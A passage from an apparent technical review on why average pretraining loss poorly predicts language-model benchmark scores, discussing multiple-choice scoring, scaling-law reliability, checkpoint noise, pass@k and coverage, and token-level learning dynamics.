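| 8 (unmodified) | 8 | 6.64 | 2.59 | 81.65 |
| 6 | 6 | +4.08% | +1.72% | 79.05 |
| 6 | 8 | −1.61% | +0.68% | 80.55 |
| 6 | 16 | +1.81% | +3.29% | 82.40 |

The setting with the best perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, scored 1.10 points lower on MMLU than the unmodified model. The drop has a p-value of 0.021, which is not very strong evidence given that Chen and Yao tested seven settings on this model. On 500 GSM8K problems, the same setting matched the unmodified model's score. The setting with 16 weights had worse perplexity but scored highest on MMLU, although its 0.75-point advantage over the unmodified model is within the noise.

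Defenders of the wrong-text view would say that Wikipedia was the wrong text for choosing a setting. Code would not have been better, since with six experts its loss is also lower with 8 weights than with 16. Loss on exam-like text was not measured. If it were also lower with 8 weights, the mismatch would have to come from how MMLU turns predictions into a score, since the test only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

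### Slicing by subject and slicing by difficulty

Selecting text by subject keeps every token in the chosen documents, including the trivial and the unpredictable ones, while selecting by difficulty takes individual tokens from all kinds of documents, such as an unexpected turn in a proof or an unexpected remark in a blog. The subject selection is the same for every model, but the difficulty selection depends on which model's losses define it. Tokens can also be selected by other rules, such as whether they depend on something much earlier in the document.

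To tell whether subject or difficulty matters more, researchers would need to divide the same validation text by both. They would separate easy tokens from hard but learnable ones, within both mathematics and ordinary web text, and then compare models with nearly equal average loss. If subject matters, loss on both easy and hard tokens in mathematical text should predict mathematics scores, and loss on hard tokens in ordinary web text should add nothing. If difficulty matters, loss on hard tokens should predict mathematics scores even when the tokens come from documents without any mathematics. Perhaps only the hard tokens within mathematical text would predict those scores, in which case a useful subset would have to be chosen by both subject and difficulty.

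Training experiments could also separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject. One could give hard tokens more weight while keeping the mixture of subjects fixed, and a second could change the mixture while keeping the range of difficulty fixed. Kim and colleagues' filter comes close to the second experiment, but it did not control for difficulty, so the documents it kept may have been easier or harder to predict than the ones it removed.

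## The view that an average cannot determine the score

The hard-text and wrong-text views both imply that loss would predict scores if developers measured it on the right tokens. The fifth explanation is that even the right tokens may not be enough, because averaging the losses removes information that the score depends on. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct option beats the wrong ones, but the loss on the correct option doesn't measure the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong ones. When evaluators sample several answers to each question, the score also depends on how evenly the model's chances of success are spread across the questions.

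### One multiple-choice question

The table shows invented answer probabilities for one four-option question at four checkpoints of a training run. The model picks the answer with the highest probability.

| Checkpoint | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Loss on correct answer (nats) | Correct answer's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
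| 2 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 3.91 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 3.51 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 3.22 | 0.40 | 0 |

The loss on the correct answer falls at every step. Between the first two checkpoints, the probability of the correct answer doubles, but the score stays at zero because a wrong answer is still more probable. A smaller increase then makes the correct answer the most probable, and it scores a point. By the last checkpoint, the probability of the correct answer has risen by another third, but that of the strongest wrong answer has doubled and is again higher, so the score returns to zero.

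A model can assign more probability to wrong answers because it has learned something useful. In the question about mould spores, a model that learns to predict a piece of protective equipment will assign more probability to all four options.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines which steps in scoring weaken the link between training computation and test results. The researchers tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to 40 per cent when they divided the correct answer's probability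 by the total probability of the available options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

The wrong options must cause the first drop, since nothing else enters the calculation at that stage. Their probability also tended to rise with more training, but it varied by several orders of magnitude between cases where the correct answer had the same probability. The Brier score, which Du and colleagues had used as a continuous alternative to accuracy, did not solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

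Part of the second drop comes from how rank correlation is calculated. Even if all the models in the top fifth of the scale answer a question correctly and all the others get it wrong, the rank correlation is only about 0.69.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to the correct answer. But some of them must cancel out, since Gadre and colleagues could forecast average error over 17 tasks far better than error on HellaSwag alone.

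### How often scores follow a regular trend

If wrong options matter this much, scores on individual tasks should often not follow a smooth curve as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. They counted a trend as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this standard. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

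The same task could also behave differently in another study. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from DataDecide, an open collection of models trained on different data sets, using 200 checkpoints with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean trend in DataDecide, perhaps partly because Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in DataDecide only because those models covered a narrow range of losses.

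Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute that task scores are unpredictable. Their formula leaves out loss and relates accuracy directly to training computation C:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that random guessing scores zero. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in computation would halve −log Q, and Q would rise from 25 per cent to 50, then 71, then 84 per cent.

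The Apple team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on SciQ's science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they trained on C4 alone, the formula fitted well on only eight tasks. Mathematics and programming scores stayed at chance because C4 has little relevant text.

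In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for the usual two-stage method, which first predicts the loss on the correct answers and then converts it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger error to the two stages, since any mistake in predicting the loss carries over into the accuracy. Loss itself was still a good guide to scores within these runs, where a simple curve relating loss to accuracy explained more than 95 per cent of the variation.

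Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from different conditions. Lourie and colleagues related scores to validation loss and examined what happens when the training data, validation text or test format changes. Their 46 tasks included many that are very hard for small models, and Gadre and colleagues had left 29 of the 46 out of their main analysis. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method fixed and, in their main analysis, used one data mixture and 20 training tokens per parameter. They chose popular benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs at least five points above chance. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differed between tasks. The same task could therefore look irregular in one study and regular in the other.

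The papers disagree about what to expect from a new task. The Apple formula only allows scores to rise, so it cannot describe a task on which they fall or change direction. Lourie and colleagues consider such behaviour common and argue that no new formula can remove it. Krajewski and colleagues did not find it on their 12 benchmarks, though they accept that it may occur on tests that combine many kinds of question. Neither paper compares training methods at equal loss, so scores could still differ between methods even if they follow a regular trend under each one.

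Later work suggests that some irregular trends come from scoring. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with each problem. Even models that score near zero without help improve smoothly as the help increases, which makes it possible to forecast the unaided scores of larger models. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error by using several validation losses instead of one. This weakens the strongest version of the view, because a few well-chosen averages may contain most of the information needed to predict scores. But fitting known scores is easier than predicting those of a model trained by a new method.

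Hu and colleagues tested whether averaging discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks after seeing the first fifth of a training run. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for curves that converted average loss into scores, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. About 90 per cent of the improvement came from using earlier scores and a more flexible method. The rest came from the probabilities of 256,000 individual validation tokens. Giving the network average probabilities instead did not help. Averaging therefore discards useful information, but recovering it improved the forecasts only slightly.

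### Scores that change between checkpoints

Some irregularity in scores is noise. The standard errors given so far reflect the choice of questions, but scores also vary when the questions stay the same. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores improved in the long run but kept rising and falling between checkpoints in every category except translation. Answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training, and larger models were not reliably more stable.

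The table shows results for the largest model over the last fifth of its checkpoints, in per cent.

| Category | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Linking names to database entries | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Exam questions | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Question answering | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 26.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 47.7 | 0.6 |

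If the multiple-choice scores varied independently, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a four-point gap would not be unusual. The true noise may be a little smaller, since these figures include any real improvement during the period.

Right-or-wrong scoring probably contributes to this instability, because a tiny change in probabilities can change the model's answer to any question on which two options are nearly tied. Translation was steady, which fits this explanation, since evaluators normally score translations on a scale. But mathematics was also steady, even though its answers are right or wrong, so scoring cannot be the only cause.

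*Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores vary more among a run's final checkpoints also tend to vary more when researchers retrain the model with different random starting parameters or a different order of text (R² values of 0.82 and 0.86). Developers can therefore estimate this noise from checkpoints they already have instead of retraining the model. When two models with equal average loss score differently, the difference is evidence that average loss does not determine the score only if it clearly exceeds the noise. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints made scores steadier and slightly higher in most categories.

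### One sample or many

Repeated sampling is also a reason why loss does not determine scores. Pass@k is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all questions, where p is the chance that a single sample is right. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, while another always gets the same tenth of the questions right and the rest wrong. Both have a pass@1 of 10 per cent. With 100 samples per question, the first model solves nearly every question, while the second still solves only a tenth.

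Real models' chances of success also vary greatly from problem to problem. On any single problem, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially as the number of samples, k, grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found much slower progress when averaging over 128 mathematical problems attempted by Pythia models, with −log(pass@k) falling only as a power of k. Progress was slower because the models had extremely small chances of success on some of the problems, which increasingly dominate the average as k grows. Krajewski and colleagues saw a similar pattern on HumanEval, where extra samples helped more for models trained with more computation.

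Further training can also improve one end of this range while worsening the other. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, therefore reports pass@k for k from 1 to 256. It warns that if pass@1 rises but pass@256 falls below the original model's, the method has not extended what the model can solve.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proposed a measure that takes the number of samples into account. It compares the probability a model gives to a whole answer with the answer's probability in the data, meaning the process that generated the training text:

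Cov_N = the chance that p_data(answer) / p_model(answer) ≥ N, for an answer drawn from the data

A lower value means better coverage, despite the name. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 in the data and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 500. The answer then counts as missed at N = 100, and 100 samples from the model would probably not include it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the removable part of the loss, is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio. Here the mean is taken over whole answers instead of single tokens, while coverage is the share of answers whose ratio reaches a limit.

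Suppose that every question has exactly one answer in the data. Model A has a log ratio of 1 on every question, so it gives each right answer a probability of 0.37. Model B has a log ratio of 0 on 95 per cent of questions, where it is always right, and 20 on the other 5 per cent, where the right answer has a probability of about two in a billion. Their average log ratios are the same:

A: 1.00 × 1 = 1

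B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1

In this case the log ratio is also the loss on the whole answer, so the two models have exactly the same average loss. Their success rates, in per cent, are very different:

| Samples per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| 7 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

Model B is much better with one sample, but model A overtakes it with seven. With 100 samples, A can find every answer, while B almost always misses the same 5 per cent, so Cov₁₀₀ is 0 for A and 5 per cent for B.

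Average loss still limits how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues proved that, for N greater than e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

With an average KL divergence of 1 and N = 100, a model can miss at most 28 per cent of answers. Chen and colleagues constructed a case that nearly reaches this limit, with about 27 per cent missed. A developer who knows only the average can therefore conclude only that the model misses between 0 and 28 per cent of answers.

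The bound becomes useless for long answers because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer, and at that level the bound does not rule out a model that misses every answer. Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths of different lengths through networks. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not get worse.

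They also give a theoretical reason why coverage can be good even when KL divergence is large. Suppose an answer occurs once in 10,000 cases and never appears in the training set, so the model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.01 per cent of answers. More generally, they prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves KL divergence. For a simplified kind of model, the result depends on the total uncertainty across the answer's tokens instead of on the answer's length. If most tokens are nearly certain, the few uncertain ones account for most of that total.

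### Falling loss and worsening coverage

In another path-finding experiment, Chen and colleagues showed that lower loss can directly harm coverage. Each problem was a network of numbered points in ten layers, and the model had to write a path from the first layer to the last. The eight middle layers had four points each. Only one point led onward in six of these layers, and two points did in the other two, so there were four valid paths.

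The training answers used only one of these paths. In 90 per cent of the problems, the path followed a rule about odd and even numbers wherever there was a choice, and in the other 10 per cent it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

The researchers trained a small model on a balanced mixture that included both rules, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved until the model had learned both kinds of problem about equally well, then got worse as the model increasingly favoured the common rule. KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small numbers of samples, but coverage predicted it better for large numbers.

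A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart and divides its probability between the two paths:

| Probability of common rule's path | Probability of rare rule's path | Average loss (nats) | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 50.0 | 96.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 82.0 | 94.1 |

Matching the true proportions minimises loss and improves pass@1, but it leaves the rare path too unlikely to appear reliably in five samples, so pass@5 falls.

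Chen and colleagues designed the experiment to produce this conflict, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. A model able to recognise which rule applied could have improved on both measures. However, Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by another team in which success with many samples also declined as training continued.

The idea is hard to test on ordinary text because coverage, like the loss floor, depends on unknown true probabilities. Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints with one another. For each checkpoint, they count the held-out answers to which another checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. They repeat this against every other checkpoint, record the largest count, and choose the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. In the path experiment, this method selected better checkpoints for repeated sampling than selecting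 by lowest KL divergence.

Coverage also measures how well a model reproduces the answers in the data, which may differ from solving the task. If the data contain few correct answers, good coverage does not guarantee a good score. A model that reaches the right result with wording or reasoning unlike the data's can have poor coverage and still score well. Chen and colleagues suggest a version of coverage that compares only the probabilities of final answers.

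### Whether dividing up the loss would help

In the example of models A and B, dividing the questions by difficulty would reveal the difference, since all of B's loss comes from 5 per cent of them. In this respect, coverage is close to the hard-text view. But which part of the loss matters depends on the number of samples as well as on the text. Reducing B's log ratio on its hard questions from 20 to 3 would raise its success on them from almost zero to 99 per cent with 100 samples, but to only 5 per cent with one. Reducing A's log ratio from 1 to 0 would raise its success by 63 percentage points with one sample and by practically nothing with 100.

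Dividing up the loss is less useful for predicting multiple-choice scores. To find out whether a model gives the correct option the highest probability, developers also have to measure the probabilities of the wrong options, which amounts to running the benchmark.

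## Are loss reductions concentrated on a minority of tokens?

The hard-text view depends on the claim that, late in training, most of the improvement in loss comes from a minority of tokens. Researchers can check this without a benchmark, but they have to record the loss on each token separately. If they only know that average loss fell by 0.01 nats between two checkpoints, they can't tell whether every token improved by 0.01 nats or one token in a hundred improved by 1 nat while the rest stayed the same.

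Comparing two finished models can reveal concentrated gains. Hang and colleagues found that their model with smaller starting parameters had a lower average loss because of large gains on a minority of tokens. But this kind of comparison doesn't show how gains build up during training. To see that, researchers must follow the same tokens from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Early evidence of sudden improvements

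Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a number sequence, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most widely useful quanta first. Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and learning it lowers the loss there from b to E. After n quanta, the average loss is approximately

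L = E + c (b − E) n^(−α)

where c is a constant. This has the same form as the usual scaling law, so a smooth curve can be the sum of many sudden steps. In an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, a small network did learn each subtask abruptly while its average loss fell smoothly.

Ordinary text fitted the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation.

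Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), followed tokens through training instead of across model sizes. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different random starting values and a different text order, and recorded its loss on a million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints. The loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly, and tended to do so at similar points in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves.

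This repetition matters because noise alone can make gains look concentrated. If researchers rank tokens by how much their loss fell between two checkpoints, the top of the list will show large gains even if every change was random. A fair test would select the tokens in one run and measure their gains in another. The agreement between runs suggests that real differences would remain in such a test.

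Chang and colleagues also found that models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end and were less likely to forget them, where forgetting means a lasting rise in loss. Some high-loss tokens hardly improved. *Rho-1* (2024), an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper on selective training, likewise distinguished easy tokens from hard ones whose loss does not settle.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped pieces of text by how their loss changed during training. Some groups corresponded to recognisable new abilities whose sudden appearance did not show in the average loss.

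### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues studied the same question on a larger scale, with more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code. They varied one quantity at a time:

| Quantity varied | Main runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
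| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

The largest models were therefore trained on only 10 billion tokens. Even the longest run was short compared with the 4.19 trillion tokens of ZGCM-1's general training, so the study provides little direct evidence about the last stages of a modern training run.

For each validation token, the researchers fitted the loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

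loss = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the number of training steps in one group of runs, and the amount of data or the model size in the other two. Δ is the total drop in loss, and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. The learning time, τ, is the point at which half of the drop has happened. Δ can be negative, so the curve can also describe a token whose loss rises.

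Suppose a token has a final loss of 0.5 nats, a drop of 2 nats and a learning time of 50,000 steps, with λ equal to 0.4 per thousand steps. Its loss stays close to 2.5 nats for the first 30,000 steps, then falls to 2.26 at step 45,000, 1.5 at step 50,000 and 0.74 at step 55,000, and levels off near 0.5. About three quarters of the drop happens between steps 45,000 and 55,000.

In the real data, the median drop was 0.815 nats, so the token's probability a little more than doubled. A sigmoid with a small λ describes a slow decline over the whole run, so a good fit does not prove that learning was sudden. The unsmoothed curves are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues show 50 of them, with learning times from all stages of training, and the loss usually drops within a limited stretch. They chose examples with a strong signal, but they also released the curves for a million tokens, so others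 can check how typical these examples are.

### Rebuilding the loss curve

If tokens improve mainly around their learning times, the speed at which average loss falls should depend on how many tokens the model is learning at that moment. Wang and colleagues express this as

speed at step a ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

The function p(τ) describes how learning times are distributed, so it is high where the model learns many tokens. The function g is the average learning pulse: it gives the speed at which a typical token's loss falls at each distance from its learning time. The expression a − τ is that distance, and the integral adds up the contributions of tokens with every possible learning time. If pulses are short compared with the run, the formula reduces to

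speed ≈ share of tokens learned per step × average drop per token

If a model's loss falls by 0.8 nats on the one token in a thousand that it learns over 1,000 training steps, and doesn't change on the rest, its average loss falls by 0.0008 nats.

The researchers divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the pulse had nearly the same shape in every group. The groups differed greatly in size, since the model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. Combining the measured distribution of learning times with a single shared pulse closely reproduced the speed at which average loss fell. The match held for training steps, amount of data and model size. In further tests on models with 19 million parameters, using different training mixtures and tokenizers, the rebuilt curve explained 96 to 99 per cent of the variation in speed.

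On this account, late progress is slow because the model learns fewer new tokens, though the loss on each newly learned token still falls substantially. By the earlier estimate, ZGCM-1's average loss fell by 0.01 nats between 2.5 and 3.9 trillion training tokens. If the loss on each newly learned token fell by 0.815 nats, that drop would correspond to roughly 1.2 per cent of the text, after subtracting tokens the model forgot.

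The close match is partly a product of the method, because if the sigmoids describe individual tokens well, their average has to resemble the average loss. The more informative result is that one pulse shape works for all tokens, which means differences in timing account for most of the curve. But an accurate reconstruction does not rule out other causes. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes a power law in training time to cross-entropy and softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When few continuations are plausible, softmax and cross-entropy make part of the loss fall in proportion to the inverse cube root of training time. This could produce slow improvement on many nearly certain tokens at once. Wang and colleagues reject the idea that each token's loss follows its own power law, but mainly based on example curves.

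Even if this account is right, it only partly supports the hard-text view's prediction. If so, the gains at each stage of training are concentrated on a minority of tokens, but those tokens change from one stage to the next. A set of tokens chosen because it improved between two checkpoints might therefore improve little between the next two.

### Gains that cancel

The sigmoids smooth over a lot of movement, since the loss on a single token keeps rising and falling throughout training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of this movement cancels out. They write the change in average loss as

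|ΔL| = M × (1 − D)

where M is the average size of the change on a token, ignoring its direction, and D is the proportion that cancels. If half the tokens improve by 1 nat and the other half get worse by 1 nat, M is 1, D is 1 and average loss does not change.

They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared each checkpoint with one twice as far into training. At around step 5,000, the loss began to fall much more slowly. The table shows approximate values from before and after this slowdown. The gains and losses follow from M and D.

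| Quantity (nats per token, except D) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, M | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Proportion that cancels, D | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gains on tokens that improved | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Losses on tokens that got worse | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Net improvement | 0.375 | 0.025 |

The loss on individual tokens was still changing a great deal after the slowdown, but increases on some tokens offset almost all the decreases on others. These changes had also become smaller, which alone would have slowed progress by a factor of 1.5, while the increased cancellation slowed it by a factor of 10.

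Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. The parameter changes that would lower loss on different tokens increasingly oppose each other, so an update that helps some tokens harms others. This happens less in larger models, perhaps because they have more parameters for which the same change helps many tokens. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of steps after the slowdown reduces loss by 0.9 per cent in the smallest model and 2.4 per cent in the one with 472 million parameters. The reduction is 3.6 per cent for OLMo-7B, whose loss curve bends in the same way.

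The hard-text view can explain why models with equal average loss score differently only if this kind of cancellation occurs. If the loss on individual tokens shifts by half a nat while the average moves by 0.025, large increases and decreases could be cancelling out. But the experiment does not show that loss fell on hard tokens and rose on easy ones.

Some cancellation is also unavoidable. Where a sentence could continue equally well with "he" or "she", raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other, so the loss falls where the text uses the first word and rises where it uses the second, without any change in the model's abilities. Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation over longer intervals, which suggests that part of it is temporary fluctuation.

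M and D also cannot show whether the net gain is concentrated. An improvement of 0.025 nats could come from loss falling by about 0.8 nats on 3 per cent of tokens while changes on the rest cancel out, or from a slight surplus of gains spread over the whole text.

### Separating rank from probability

Average loss can also hide progress by combining two things: how high the model ranks the correct token, and how much probability it gives to tokens at that rank. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate them. For each token, they count how many other vocabulary entries the model considers more likely than the correct one. This count, e, is 0 when the correct token comes first. They then define

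- p(e), the share of tokens with count e
- Q(e), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct token in those cases
- C, the sum of all the Q(e)
- q(e), which is Q(e) divided by C

Average loss is then exactly

L = −Σ p(e) log p(e) + Σ p(e) log [p(e)/q(e)] − log C

The first term, error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in practice is first place. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often the correct token appears at each rank. The third depends on confidence through C, which grows as the model gives more probability to correct tokens at their various ranks.

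Suppose the correct token ranks first in 60 per cent of cases, second in 25 per cent and third in 15 per cent, and the model typically gives it probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05 at those ranks. Then C is 0.80, and the average loss of 1.23 nats consists of 0.94 from error-entropy, 0.07 from self-alignment and 0.22 from the confidence term.

Yan and colleagues calculated the three terms for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families and tested how well each term followed a power law in model size. The table gives R² (1 would be a perfect fit) for all the models together.

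| Quantity | Wikipedia | C4 | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

They conclude that only error-entropy scales. The table supports this for the combined set, although error-entropy fits only slightly better than average loss. The contrast is weaker within single model families. Among the Qwen models, for example, self-alignment also followed a power law closely, with R² values from 0.85 to 0.95.

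If the conclusion holds, it would help explain why average loss flattens in large models. Error-entropy makes up about 80 to 90 per cent of the loss in small models, but its share shrinks as models grow. Suppose 2.7 nats of a model's 3.0-nat loss are error-entropy. Because the other 0.3 nats stay the same, halving the error-entropy lowers the loss by 45 per cent the first time, 41 per cent the second and 35 per cent the third. Self-alignment also tended to get worse with model size. A larger model could therefore rank the correct token first more often while its average loss barely improved, which could raise scores on tasks where the software takes the most likely token.

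However, an ordinary loss floor would produce the same flattening, and error-entropy includes part of that floor. If a sentence could end with either of two equally likely words, even a perfect model would rank the correct one first only half the time. Its error-entropy would be 0.69 nats, which is all of its loss. Error-entropy therefore doesn't measure how much a model has left to learn. It also combines all tokens into one number, so it doesn't show whether a fall is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many.

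### Which tokens models learn late

Wang and colleagues described the late gains more precisely by comparing average learning times across kinds of text. Their model learned books, papers and general web pages first, mathematics and factual material later, and reasoning, question answering and code last. It learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones.

Across the whole text, the model learned rare tokens later than common ones. To measure how much each token depends on distant context, the researchers found the shortest stretch of preceding text that was enough to recover 90 per cent of the model's full predictive performance. The longer this stretch was, the later the model learned the token, and this trend continued for stretches longer than 256 tokens.

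This fits the hard-text view that models may learn common patterns first and skills such as reasoning and tracking a long passage later. It also fits the wrong-text view, since ordinary web text contains little code or reasoning. The averages do not separate a subject's difficulty from its scarcity in the training mixture.

Late learning is also different from high loss. Code had the latest average learning time, yet Chen and Yao found that two Qwen models had much lower loss on Python than on Wikipedia. A model may take a long time to learn the conventions of a programming language and then predict most of a program easily. Selecting tokens by their current loss would therefore pick different tokens from selecting those the model is about to learn. The size of the drop in loss hardly depended on the subject, with medians between 0.79 and 0.86 nats.

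### Choosing text the model is ready to learn

Wang and colleagues also tested whether learning times could speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They then ranked training samples by the proportion of tokens that the reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000, they continued training with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

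A second method updated the selection during training, favouring samples whose loss it predicted would still fall the most. Over a run of 5 billion tokens, the model trained this way reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as the ordinary model.

These experiments show that the timing of learning is useful information, but they do not isolate difficult tokens. The researchers had to select whole samples, including the easy tokens, because a model needs the preceding text to predict each token. The selection may also have changed the mixture of subjects. A comparison with data that had the same mixture of subjects, but was selected without using learning times, would show how much of the benefit came from timing.

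For more control, the researchers used an artificial arithmetic task in which each problem was an expression with a single answer token, and longer expressions were harder. They paused training at three points and, each time, raised by 10 percentage points the share of problems that a reference model had learned soon after that point. Training then reached its target 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, with the largest speedup at the latest point. The change made the model learn more answers sooner, but did not make the individual drops in loss steeper. Increasing the share of problems that the reference model had learned much earlier or much later helped little.

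Another test used problems that the reference model never learned. The researchers replaced the answers to a group of these problems, 5 per cent of the training set, with random wrong ones and continued training for 10,000 steps. The results were almost the same as with correct answers, so the model was learning practically nothing from these problems at that stage. This is evidence for choosing examples just within the model's reach over the hardest ones.

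On ordinary text, all these experiments measured loss and not task scores. In the arithmetic task, accuracy improved as loss fell, starting with the shortest expressions, but only the answer token counted towards the loss. Loss on ordinary text also includes tokens that may not affect any task score. A late-learned token in a program might be the result of a calculation or a closing bracket that matches an opening one far above it, and knowing when the model learned it is not enough to tell whether any benchmark depends on it.

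## Which tokens track task scores: the hardest, the middling or the typical?

Researchers can find out which tokens matter for a benchmark by measuring several models' loss on selected tokens and checking whether it tracks the models' scores. Results so far seem to disagree. In work on long documents, scores track the loss on a small set of tokens that depend on distant text. Hang and colleagues found that their better-scoring model had improved most on moderately hard tokens. A third group found that the loss on typical tokens predicted scores best, and that a few very hard tokens made the average loss misleading.

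### Tokens that depend on distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, studied models that can take in tens of thousands of tokens at once. They began with LongEval, a test where the model must find one line in a long list and repeat the number stored there. Most of a correct reply is a set phrase that the model can copy from the question, so only the number depends on finding the right line. The table gives some results for the model Yi-6B, with perplexities converted to nats.

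| Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Loss on the number (nats) | Loss on the other tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 9,000 | 64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 19,000 | 46 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
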